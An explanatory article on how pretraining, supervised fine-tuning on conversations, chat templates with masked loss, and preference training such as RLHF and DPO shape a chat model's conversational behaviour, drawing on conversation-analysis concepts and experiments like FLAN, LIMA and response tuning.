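# Instruction tuning, dialogue training and RLHF: what each stage does to a conversational language model

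## From text predictor to conversation partner: the stages and the terms

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that people use by exchanging messages with it. Developers first train a network on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, which gives them a base model. They then train the base model further, usually on examples of good answers and conversations, and after that on judgements about which of two answers is better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these later stages, Lambert (2025) traces the training on judgements to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control.

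An ambiguous question shows the difference the stages make. "Who won the football final?" doesn't specify which sport the asker means by football, or which final. The continuations below are invented examples of what one model might write at three points in its training.

| Point in training | Possible continuation (invented) |
|---|---|
| Base model | "Who scored the winning goal? Who was man of the match? Send your answers to the sports desk by Friday." |
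| After instruction tuning | "Argentina won the final." |
| After preference training | "Argentina won the 2022 World Cup final, beating France 4–2 on penalties after a 3–3 draw. It was the country's third title. I can list the goalscorers too, if you'd like!" |

The base model produces a plausible piece of a quiz page, since such a question often appears among others. After instruction tuning, the model answers the question, but it picks one of many possible finals without saying so. The preference-trained version's answer is longer and warmer, and it names the tournament, so someone who meant the Super Bowl can notice the mismatch. None of the three asks which final the user means. A real model might, if the people who wrote its example answers asked such questions, or if the people who compared its answers preferred those that did.

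### The stages

In pretraining, the model works through text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and training raises the probability it gives to the token that comes next. *Lecture 1* of the course that accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book puts the usual quantity at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. A trillion tokens is three to five terabytes of text. The resulting model completes text. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

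Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but trains on different text, raising the probability of target responses that somebody has supplied. Instruction tuning is SFT on single prompts, each paired with a good response. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter gives the standard example, in which a base model may continue "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy, while an instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris. Dialogue training is SFT on whole multi-turn conversations, so some of the target responses, such as a reply to "no, the other one", make sense only given the earlier turns.

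In preference training, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the model learns from that choice rather than from a target response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives a response a score predicting how much raters would like it. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same kind of pairs but trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model or repeated writing and scoring. DPO is not reinforcement learning, so a model whose only preference training was DPO has had no RLHF. Both methods usually keep the model close to a reference model, a frozen checkpoint (saved version) from before the stage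 began.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model still writes answers that are then scored, but by a program instead of raters. This works when a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that must pass tests. No comparable program can check whether the model would have done better to ask a clarifying question, such as which final the user meant.

Manning, which publishes Lambert's book, summarises its first chapter as saying that instruction tuning teaches format and basic content patterns, while RLHF shapes the whole response, including its style, warmth and fit with what people prefer. The knowledge in the answer comes largely from pretraining. Manning calls this an intuition. It is a reasonable first guess about what each stage does, but it doesn't give dialogue training a separate role.

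Writers use all these names loosely. The RLHF Book uses "instruction fine-tuning", "instruction tuning" and "SFT" interchangeably, which leaves no separate word for training on conversations. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) describes GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "instruction-tuned", though their makers also use preference training, so the term there means little more than "finished". "Post-training" has the broadest use. *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) applies it even to test-time scaling, which is mostly extra computation while the model is answering and involves no training in the ordinary sense.

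From here on, SFT means any training on given target responses. Instruction tuning is SFT on single prompts, and dialogue training is SFT on conversations. Preference training covers RLHF and DPO. Post-training means any training after pretraining.

### Turns, repair and common ground

Describing how a training stage changes a model's conversation requires an account of what conversation involves. Language model researchers borrow accounts that mostly predate the models and come from sociologists and psychologists who studied recordings of ordinary talk.

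Turn-taking is the ordering of who speaks when. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, began from facts that anyone can observe. For the most part one person talks at a time, the change from one speaker to the next comes with little gap or overlap, and nobody fixes the order or length of turns beforehand. Their explanation is that speakers build turns from units (a sentence, a clause, sometimes a single word) whose end a listener can see coming. At each possible end a short set of rules applies:

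1. If the current speaker has selected the next one, that person has the right and the obligation to speak.
2. If not, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may go on, and the rules apply again at the next possible end.

In one transcript, Sara selects Ben by asking "Ben you want some?", and he accepts. In another, Jim asks the group whether anyone has read a story about Walter Mitty, without selecting anyone, and Ken and Roger both volunteer an answer.

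A typed chat settles most turn-taking in advance. The chat template, the fixed markup that labels each turn as system, user or assistant, makes user and assistant alternate, so the model never has to compete for a turn. The template does not determine where the model stops or what it does with its turn. Sacks and colleagues treated a fixed order of turns as a sign of some other system, such as a debate, so by their test a typed chat is not quite conversation.

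Repair is how speakers deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, chose "repair" over "correction" because the trouble need not be an error. A speaker searching for a name is also repairing. They call the talk that needs repair the trouble source, and they distinguish the person who starts a repair from the person who completes it. Speakers can start a repair during the turn that contains the trouble or just after that turn. The listener can start one in the next turn, as when one person reports that Sibbie's sister has had a baby boy and the other says "Who?" The first speaker has another chance in the turn after that. Listeners nearly always wait until the turn is over, often slightly longer, and then tend only to point out the trouble and let the speaker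 fix it, even when they clearly know the answer. If a chat model responded to the football question with "Which final?", it would be starting a repair in the next turn.

Listeners sometimes misunderstand a speaker without noticing. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair After Next Turn*, describes how these misunderstandings come to light. Every reply shows how its speaker understood the turn before, so the first speaker can tell from the reply that they were misunderstood. In his example, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He answers "Most of 'em" and starts pointing. She tells him that she doesn't mean the shelters, she means the roads. Her correction is called a third-position repair because it follows her question, in first position, and his reply, in second. Such repairs often begin with "no", followed by a rejection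 of the wrong reading, then "I mean" and the right one. Schegloff separates them from slips that a speaker fixes one turn late without having been misunderstood. For example, Hannah says that a man will make his own paintings, hears "Mm hm", and changes "paintings" to "frames", but the "Mm hm" revealed no misunderstanding. The 1977 paper had listed both cases together.

A user who gets the World Cup result and types "No, I meant the Super Bowl" is clarifying their own earlier question, which is a third-position repair. Lachenmaier and colleagues stretch the term when they apply it to language models. They let a model answer a mathematics problem, send it "Are you sure?", and call this a repair initiation in third position. In Schegloff's scheme, this challenge is a next-turn repair, because the trouble source is the model's answer rather than an earlier turn by the user. A model should accept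 "I meant the Super Bowl", since users are the authority on what they meant, but it should not give way to "Are you sure?" when its first answer was right.

Common ground is what the people in a conversation take each other to know and assume. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argue that adding something to it requires speaker and listener both to believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, a condition they call the grounding criterion. They objected to theories on which saying a thing is enough, since the listener may have misheard, or may think that "she" refers to Diane when the speaker means Connie. On their account, one person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of understanding. The weakest evidence is continued attention. Stronger kinds, in increasing order, are starting on a relevant next contribution,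 saying "uh huh", paraphrasing, and repeating the words verbatim, as people do with telephone numbers. A listener who is unsure checks first. Asked what to do about "this boy", one man in their recordings says "Duveen?", gets an "m" in return, and only then answers.

Traum, in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, found the scheme hard to build into a working dialogue system. When someone says "Move the boxcar to Corning", the presentation is complete if the listener replies "ok", but not if the speaker first adds "and load it with oranges". A system can't tell which case it is in from the opening words alone. Traum also observed that carrying on to the next thing can be a sign of either understanding or obliviousness. In his own model, single utterances perform grounding acts, such as acknowledging, repairing and requesting a repair, so that a system can track grounding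 as the conversation proceeds.

Work on language models has mostly needed a shorter list of grounding acts. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) uses three. A clarification request checks what an earlier utterance meant. A follow-up question takes that meaning as understood and asks for more. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals understanding explicitly. The paper cites a test for telling the first two apart, which is to put "O.K." in front of the question. "O.K., do you mean the World Cup?" sounds wrong, so the question is a clarification request, whereas "O.K., did you watch it?" sounds fine, so it is a follow-up.

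Their count is stricter than Clark and Schaefer's notion of evidence. An acknowledgement counts only if it makes up the whole utterance, so "I understand" followed by a paragraph of advice does not count. A reply that begins "Argentina won the 2022 World Cup final" doesn't count either, even though it shows the user exactly how the model interpreted the question. A low count is therefore good evidence that a model seldom checks its understanding before it answers, but much weaker evidence that it fails to show the user how it interpreted the question.

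### Crediting a habit to a stage

Most released chat models have been through several training stages, so it is hard to attribute a given habit to any one stage. Tülu 3 405B, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI built on the Llama 3.1 405B base, responds to the unfinished sentence about the president in 2006 with a short statement that it was George W. Bush and the dates of his two terms. The RLHF Book describes the model as trained with RLHF "and other post-training tools", and comparing a base model with the finished one shows only the combined effect of those tools. The starting point is also less simple than the word "base" suggests. According to the RLHF Book's lecture, base models are becoming more flexible through better data mixtures and midtraining, a further phase of training before post-training begins.

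Comparing finished models is no better for this purpose. Lachenmaier and colleagues found strong differences in how five models handle repair, but the models come from different companies and differ in size, data and training history.

Shaikh and colleagues gave models transcripts of emotional-support conversations and had them write the supporter's next message. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 instruct model asked a follow-up question in 29% of messages, about the same as the human supporters' 28%, while ChatGPT 3.5 did so in 11%. The gap is large, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell from it which difference in training was responsible. A Mistral model asked follow-up questions in 20% of messages after SFT and 16% after DPO. That drop is small and the confidence intervals overlap, but only one training stage separates the two checkpoints, so if the drop is real, DPO on that set of preference pairs caused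 it. The RLHF Book now comes with a library of model responses from successive post-training stages, which lets readers make similar comparisons themselves.

Where no intermediate checkpoints exist, researchers can take one base model and run the stages again with one left out or one dataset changed. An exercise in the RLHF Book does this on a small scale. It trains a one-billion-parameter base model from the OLMo 2 family with SFT on a set of human-written examples and prints the model's answers to the same prompts every 50 steps. At the start, the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps, it answers concisely and stops. SFT accounts for the change because the model received no other training in between.

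Either kind of result is shown only for the data and order of stages used in the experiment. For instance, a model may ask fewer clarifying questions after DPO because of what the raters preferred, and other raters' preferences might have led it to ask more. Later stages can also hide the effects of earlier ones. According to the RLHF Book, further training can help a model recover from some of the noise in its instruction-tuning data. The absence of a fault in a finished model is therefore poor evidence that instruction tuning didn't introduce it.

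## How templates and masked loss teach a model to take its turn

In a typed chat, the order of turns is fixed, but the model still has to end its own turn. It learns to do this during SFT, from a single extra token at the end of each example reply. How well it learns depends on how developers turn a conversation into a string of tokens and which of those tokens they train the model to predict.

### From messages to one string

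A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, so a chat template converts the list of messages into one. Many templates descend from ChatML, which the RLHF Book describes as an early attempt by OpenAI to standardise the format. These templates write every message as an opening marker, the name of the role, a line break, the text, and then the end-of-turn token. The opening marker and the end-of-turn token are special entries in the model's vocabulary, separate from ordinary words and punctuation.

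Suppose a user asks who won the football final, the model asks which one, and the user replies. The string starts with the opening marker, the word "user", a line break, "Who won the football final?" and the end-of-turn token. The model's question, "Which final?", has the same wrapping, with "assistant" in place of "user". The user's reply, "The Super Bowl", is wrapped like the first message. The string ends with the opening marker, the word "assistant" and a line break, and the model continues from there.

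The software writes the label that starts the model's turn, and the model writes the text and the end-of-turn token. When that token appears, the software stops generating and waits for the user. The template code in the RLHF Book raises an error if user and assistant messages don't alternate, so an application whose user sends two messages in a row would have to join them into one.

Recent templates also write the first few tokens of the assistant's turn, to control whether the model reasons before it answers. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an open Nvidia model whose template puts the reasoning between a pair of tags. The model answers directly if the template supplies an empty pair, and reasons first if it supplies only the opening tag. The template in *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) always adds an opening tag, so that model always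 reasons. In *EngGPT2*, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) describe an Italian model with further markers before the tag, which are used to select English or Italian reasoning and, optionally, a compressed version of it. They introduce the final template during SFT, when the model learns what each marker means.

### The loss, with a worked example

The loss is the number that training tries to make small. For SFT on a conversation, it is

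L = −Σ mₜ · ln p(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gives it given all earlier tokens, and the sum runs over the whole conversation. The loss mask m is 1 for each token the assistant wrote, including the end-of-turn token, and 0 for the rest. If m were 1 everywhere, this would be the pretraining loss.

The assistant's label also gets a 0, because the software always supplies it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows this for Llama 3.1, where the loss starts just after the header that opens the assistant's turn. The masked tokens stay in the model's input, so the user's question still affects every probability in the reply, but the loss excludes the model's predictions of the question itself.

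Take the reply "Which final?" and some invented probabilities from a model early in SFT.

| Token | Probability p | Loss, −ln p | Strength of push, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.90 |
| final | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| ? | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.20 |
| end-of-turn token | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.75 |
| Whole reply | 0.01 | 4.605 | |

The four probabilities multiply to 0.01, which is the model's chance of writing exactly this reply and then stopping. The last column shows how hard the loss pushes up the raw score behind each probability. "Which" gets the strongest push, since the model would usually begin with something else, such as a guess at the answer. The end-of-turn token gets the second strongest. If training doubled its probability to 0.50 and changed nothing else, the loss would fall by 0.693, to 3.912.

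In this example the model stops after the question mark only one time in four. Otherwise it keeps writing, and because pretraining has taught it that an answer often follows a question, it may well write the user's next line, "The World Cup", and reply to that. If a developer left the end-of-turn token out of the loss, SFT could still improve the wording of the replies, but nothing in it would directly raise the 0.25 probability of stopping. Developers can do this by accident. They pad short examples to a common length and mask the padding. If they use the end-of-turn token as padding and mask every copy, they also mask the copies that end real replies.

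In the RLHF Book's small training exercise, the base model's rambling included malformed role markers, so it was writing parts of further turns. Clean endings appeared during SFT. The exercise trains the words and the stop token together, so it can't separate their effects, but the loss gives a clear reason to credit the stop token for those endings.

The model also learns where to stop from where the example replies end. Short replies influence this less than their number suggests. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the standard loss as one average over all the response tokens in a dataset. Under that formula, a 400-token answer contributes a hundred times as many terms as a four-token reply such as "Which final?". A dataset could therefore contain a fair number of clarifying questions that together make up very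 little of the loss.

### Which replies to count

A conversation usually contains several assistant replies, and the RLHF Book describes two common ways to train on them. Developers can compute the loss on every assistant reply, or only on the last one, with everything before it used as context. They can also unroll the conversation, so that one with three assistant replies becomes three training examples, each ending at a different reply.

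Unrolling makes less difference than it seems to. A model predicts each token only from earlier ones, so its prediction of the second reply is the same whether or not a third follows. Three unrolled examples that each count only their last reply therefore give the same total loss as one example that counts all three replies, but they take more compute because the model processes the opening three times. If developers count only the last reply and don't unroll, the model isn't trained directly to produce the earlier replies.

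Computing the loss on only the last reply is sometimes desirable. For example, the assistant might answer the football question with the World Cup result, the user might type "No, I meant the Super Bowl", and the assistant might then give the right winner. Loss on the last reply teaches the model to accept the correction without also teaching it to make the initial wrong guess, as loss on every reply would.

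Reasoning models complicate this. Yang and colleagues keep the reasoning a model has written since the most recent user message and discard any earlier reasoning. The example must therefore include the first reply's reasoning when training on that reply, but omit it when training on the second. A plain single pass can't contain both versions, so a developer who wants to train on both replies needs separate examples.

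Preference training also requires deciding where to cut a conversation into examples. After SFT, Ciarfaglia and colleagues used a variant of DPO, with one preference example for each assistant message and the full history up to that point. Their model was therefore trained on comparisons of replies from the middle of conversations as well as opening answers.

### Loss on the prompt as well

The usual argument for masking the prompt is that the model should learn to answer users, not imitate them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds that loss on the prompt wastes training signal and may lead the model to memorise prompts. Experiments only partly support this.

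In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) computed the loss on the instruction as well as the response, leaving out only the template's tokens. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on seven datasets and compared the results with ordinary masking. On one set of about 3,000 examples, the average score over 18 language tasks rose from 46.58 with ordinary masking to 48.95. On a set with long prompts and short answers, the win rate on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the responses, rose from a very low 4.42% to 9.78%. On LIMA, a set of 1,030 examples, the win rate hardly changed, from 33.06% to 32.94%.

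Shi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Short answers give the model few tokens to learn from, so it soon memorises them, and having to predict the prompt as well slows this down. Models trained with loss on the prompt did worse on their training data but better on new data, and their outputs copied the training examples less closely. These results go against the worry about memorisation, at least where answers are short or examples few. Shi and colleagues don't propose the method as a general replacement for masking.

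Chatterjee and colleagues tested intermediate loss weights by giving prompt tokens and response tokens each a weight of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Excluding the case where both are zero, this makes 35 settings. They trained five models on three datasets with each setting, producing 525 trained models in all. Ordinary masking did not have the best average score in any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset, and full weight on all tokens had the best in one. The best setting beat ordinary masking by about 6.55% on average.

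Those results are weaker evidence against masking than they seem. If all 35 settings were equally good and chance decided each winner, ordinary masking would still win none of 15 contests about 65% of the time. Choosing the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks used to measure the gain also inflates it. Some differences are too large to dismiss, though. Mistral 7B, trained on about 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, rose from 53.24 to 64.02 with a weight of 0.6 on the prompt and 0.4 on the response. The gains also persisted when Chatterjee and colleagues followed SFT with DPO.

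A smaller test also found higher scores with loss on the prompt. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) compares two training runs that use 30,000 synthetic examples and differ only in masking. The average score was 39.4 with loss on the prompt and 38.7 without it. The gap was wider when English and French were excluded, with averages of 31.8 and 29.7.

These experiments mostly measured knowledge, reasoning and answer quality, so they provide little evidence about turn-taking. But in a multi-turn conversation, the prompt includes the user's later messages, and a developer who includes those messages in the loss trains the model to write the user's turns as well as its own.

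### Packing conversations together

Most conversations are much shorter than the longest sequence a model can train on, so developers pack several into one. Ciarfaglia and colleagues fill sequences of 32K tokens with independent examples, most of them under 4,096 tokens long, and never split an example across two sequences. An attention mask, which controls what the model can read, stops it from reading one example while processing another. The loss mask can't do this because it controls only what the model must predict.

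Both precautions keep each reply with its question. Without the attention mask, the model could learn to answer the football question while attending to the tax problem from another conversation. If a sequence ended mid-reply, the rest of the reply, including its end-of-turn token, would start a new sequence with no question before it. Such cuts are acceptable in pretraining, but the RLHF Book notes that instruction tuning uses whole sequences.

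Ciarfaglia and colleagues also exclude from the loss the tokens that packing introduces, which they list as padding, separators and structural delimiters. This is harmless as long as the "structural delimiters" don't include the token that ends the assistant's turn.

Settings vary widely among the three recent models.

| Model | Longest sequence in SFT | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | 32K tokens | 5 |
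| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 256K tokens | about 1.5 |
| INTELLECT-3, general stage | 65K tokens | 1 |
| INTELLECT-3, agentic stage | 98K tokens | 2 |

The longer sequences are mainly for long reasoning and tool use. According to Senghaas and colleagues, the second SFT stage of INTELLECT-3 is meant to keep the model stable over long tasks, beyond the 65K tokens of the first stage.

### What the mask leaves on the user's side

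Under the usual mask, SFT doesn't train the model to predict the user's words. Training on the assistant's replies can still change what the model would write in the user's place, because the same weights predict both speakers.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, tested this with a coin flip, a method that Anthropic researchers had used on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the prompt, a user describes two tasks, one harmless and one harmful, and says a coin will decide which to request. The prompt ends just before the user reports the result, so the next word is part of the user's turn. Nothing in the prompt favours heads or tails.

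Nguyen paired each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones and wrote every pair in four versions, giving 400 items. The four versions cancel out any bias toward the word "heads" or toward the task that comes first. The score is the probability of the harmless outcome minus that of the harmful one, so a fair coin scores 0. Base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families stayed near 0, with a mild exception in the largest Qwen, but most of the finished models did not. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.078, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.577, and Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.662, which means it gave the harmless outcome an average probability of about 83%.

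OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct has public checkpoints from each stage, so Nguyen could look for the point where the bias appeared. The bias score was about 0.10 in the base model, stayed flat through SFT and rose to about 0.40 after DPO. A sister model trained for reasoning went through the same kinds of stages but never developed the bias. Its DPO pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning, while the Instruct model's pairs compared chat responses. Nguyen concludes that preferences about the assistant's conduct caused the shift, rather than DPO itself. That is plausible, but the two pipelines also differ in other ways.

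SFT can move the bias too. Nguyen also tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice, with loss on the assistant's turns only and ordinary, harmless questions from users. On Llama 3.1 8B, training on risky financial advice took the score from 0.078 to −0.17, so the model now tended to predict that the user's coin would favour the *harmful* task. The users' questions gave no grounds for this shift. The result is the clearest evidence that the mask doesn't confine the effects of training to the assistant's turn. It is less clear what changed inside the model, because the results fit both of Nguyen's explanations. One is that the assistant's character now affects how the model represents the user, and the other is that training has biased the predictor as a whole.

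Developers often test an assistant by having a second model play the user. These simulated users tend to be too polite, too thorough and too patient, and the same spillover may explain why. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. They took 720 real conversations, 30 from each of 24 types, and had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They then subtracted the average assistant activation from the average user activation to get a direction, the user role vector, which they could add to the model's activations while it was writing.

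Adding the vector made requests shorter and more casual. Another model scored resemblance to real users on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 1.51 to 3.76. Steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05. The vector also made the model more likely to predict that a user would give up. Jeong and colleagues showed it 735 real conversations of eight turns and asked after each turn whether the user would leave. It predicted a departure in 48% of conversations without steering and in 67% with the strongest steering. Its predictions of when the user would leave were no more accurate, with the right turn picked in 4.4% of conversations in both conditions and a peak of 5.9% in between.

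In a mathematics-tutoring test, real students asked a clarification question in 37.1% of their messages and showed a misunderstanding in 21.5%. The unsteered simulator asked a question in 75.1% and showed a misunderstanding in only 3.6%. Strong steering raised misunderstandings to 18.9%, close to the human rate, but left questions at 73.2% and raised expressions of doubt well above the human level. An assistant trained with the unsteered simulator will therefore get many questions but few misunderstandings that need repair.

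Jeong and colleagues tested finished models, without a base model or a version trained on user turns for comparison. They show that the assistant's habits persist when the model plays the user, but not which training stage produced the habits or whether a different mask would have stopped them from persisting.

### When the template in use differs from the one in training

A model learns to end its turn with a particular token, which depends on the template. In the RLHF Book's examples, ChatML has its own end-of-turn token, while the template for the Tülu models ends the assistant's reply with a general end-of-text token. If the software checks for the wrong token, it keeps generating text even after the model has ended its turn correctly. The model will then most likely produce a new user label and a message to go with it. The output looks like a base model's rambling, even though the model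 has learned when to stop.

Removing the chat template doesn't make the model behave like the base model again. Nguyen ran the coin-flip test both inside the template and as plain text, and the bias appeared in both. It was not always stronger with the template.

Smaller mismatches are easier to miss. Yang and colleagues tested Nemotron-Cascade 2 on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer-service conversations for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The benchmark's official code deletes all the model's earlier reasoning before each new step, whereas the SFT examples kept the reasoning since the last user message. Scores were 3 to 5 points higher when the team kept that reasoning in the test too. They attribute the difference to the mismatch with training, but the deleted reasoning may also have held information the model needed, such as a plan for its next few tool calls. Keeping *all*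 the earlier reasoning, which also differs from the SFT examples, gave about the same accuracy as keeping only the reasoning since the last user message. But Yang and colleagues note that keeping all of it is closer to the format used in their reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from an unfamiliar format and how much from missing information.

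## What instruction tuning on example answers adds

The template and the masked loss work the same way whatever the example answers contain. What the answers add depends on how much the base model could already do, and researchers disagree about that.

### Training on some tasks to improve others

Early interest in instruction tuning came from a weakness of GPT-3, OpenAI's large base model from 2020. GPT-3 could often do a new task when its prompt contained a few solved examples (few-shot prompting), but it did much worse at many tasks when the prompt contained none (zero-shot prompting).

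In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues trained a 137-billion-parameter Google base model on 62 existing datasets they had rewritten as instructions. A translation example became "Please translate this sentence to French", followed by an English sentence, with the French version as the target. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset and called the resulting model FLAN.

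To test whether FLAN could do tasks it hadn't been trained on, the researchers sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and trained several versions, each with a different cluster left out. One cluster was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For the version they tested on inference, they left out the inference datasets and also the paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are so similar.

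With its best templates, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, although GPT-3 was larger. Comparing FLAN with its own base model shows more about what the tuning did. The translation scores below are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and the rest are percentages.

| Test | Base model, no examples | Base model, 5 or 10 examples in the prompt | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
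| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| ANLI, first round (inference) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

On the first three tests, a handful of examples in the prompt brought the base model almost exactly to FLAN's level. The base model could already answer trivia questions and translate French, but it needed examples to show it what to do, whereas FLAN needed only an instruction. On ANLI, the examples didn't help the base model at all, while tuning on other tasks added eight points, so the tuning seems to have added something there that the prompt could not.

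Wei and colleagues tested whether FLAN's gains came from its instructions or only from practice on many tasks. When they trained on inputs and outputs without instructions, the average over four held-out task clusters fell from 55.2 to 37.3. This comparison is unfair because the model trained without instructions was then tested with them. When they removed the mismatch by putting the dataset's name before each input in both training and testing, the average was 47.0, still about eight points below FLAN's.

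*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson et al., 2021) reports a similar experiment from about the same time. Its model, T0, has 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, and scored at least as high as GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

Wei and colleagues found that extra templates for each dataset made almost no difference, but Sanh and colleagues found that going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 datasets. Their T0 prompts, which came from 36 contributors, were more varied. In one, the administrator of a question-and-answer site asks whether two posts are similar enough to merge.

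They also disagree about small models. In Google's experiments, instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks, and Wei and colleagues suggest that the training tasks used up the models' capacity. But Sanh and colleagues saw gains at 3 billion parameters, so capacity can't be the whole explanation. They point to their more varied prompts and to their base model, which had a different architecture and was first trained to fill in missing words.

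### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The first three rows of the table fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. The name comes from the 2023 paper on LIMA, a model that got strong results after fine-tuning on only about a thousand example answers.

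If the hypothesis is right, a base model should already predict most of what a tuned model writes. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in an answer, they gave the base version the question and the preceding part of the answer, then recorded how highly it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were often words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", while the words that carried the facts mostly matched. Llama 2's chat version was trained with RLHF as well as SFT, but the pattern was similar in two other pairs where the tuned model had only SFT.

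The few tokens that differ may still matter a lot. At every position, the base model continues an answer the chat model has already started, and the differences are largest near the beginning, where an untuned model might have written another question instead. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) draw an analogy to chess, where a weak engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the other moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

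Lin and colleagues also tested how well a base model can answer with no further training. Their prompt, URIAL, is about 1,000 tokens long, describes a helpful, honest assistant and gives three example answers in a friendly, well-organised style. GPT-4 scored the model's responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT scored them for safety.

Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with only a minimal template. Plainly written examples raised the average to 3.18, and URIAL raised it to 4.33, close to the 4.46 of Vicuna, an SFT version of the same model. On Mistral 7B, URIAL scored 4.63 and the official SFT version scored 4.44.

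These scores depend heavily on style. Even the score for factual accuracy rose from 3.56 with the plain examples to 4.16 with URIAL, although the model's weights, and so its knowledge, had not changed. The new prompt may have drawn out more of what the model knew, or the style of the answers may have swayed the judge. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt can produce an assistant's manner without tuning, but weaker evidence about abilities. Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need training.

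### Learning from answers without questions

Hewitt and colleagues went further and removed the instructions from the training data. In their method, response tuning, the model trains on the LIMA answers with an empty string in place of each instruction, so the data doesn't show which answer belongs to which request. They compared each response-tuned model with an ordinary instruction-tuned one, using a judge model that corrects for length. Two equally good models would each win half the time.

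| Version of Llama 2 7B | Win rate against instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| Base model | 2.4% |
| Trained on answers alone | 43.3% |
| Trained only on school mathematics problems | 23.7% |
| Trained only on poems | 22.9% |
| Trained only on recipes | 14.6% |
| Trained only on chess games | 2.1% |
| Base model with three hand-written rules | 24.4% |

Pairing answers with instructions therefore helped, but most of the improvement came without it. Answers that begin by restating the question, and so reveal the instruction, don't seem to explain this. Fewer than 10% of the LIMA answers do so, and removing the restatements barely changed the result for a second model, OLMo 7B.

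A better explanation is that the base model already usually ranks suitable answers above unsuitable ones. Hewitt and colleagues compared the probability of the right answer to an instruction with that of a good answer to a different instruction. Llama 2 7B gave the right answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after. The untuned model seldom wrote the right answer because it gave other kinds of text, such as a further question, a higher probability than either answer. Training on answers raises the probability of answers in general, and the model's existing ranking then favors a suitable one.

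Pretraining gives base models many chances to learn this. Sanh and colleagues note that some websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which amount to supervised training data within the pretraining text. Some developers also deliberately add instruction data to pretraining, and Hewitt and colleagues couldn't rule that out for Llama 2. OLMo's developers added none intentionally, and response tuning worked about as well on OLMo as on Llama 2.

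The models trained on a single kind of text gave stranger results. Asked how US states got their names, the model trained on poems gave an ordinary prose explanation. The model trained on recipes began with a hyphen, like the ingredient lists in its training data, and then listed states with the origins of their names. Only the chess model kept producing chess games whatever the question.

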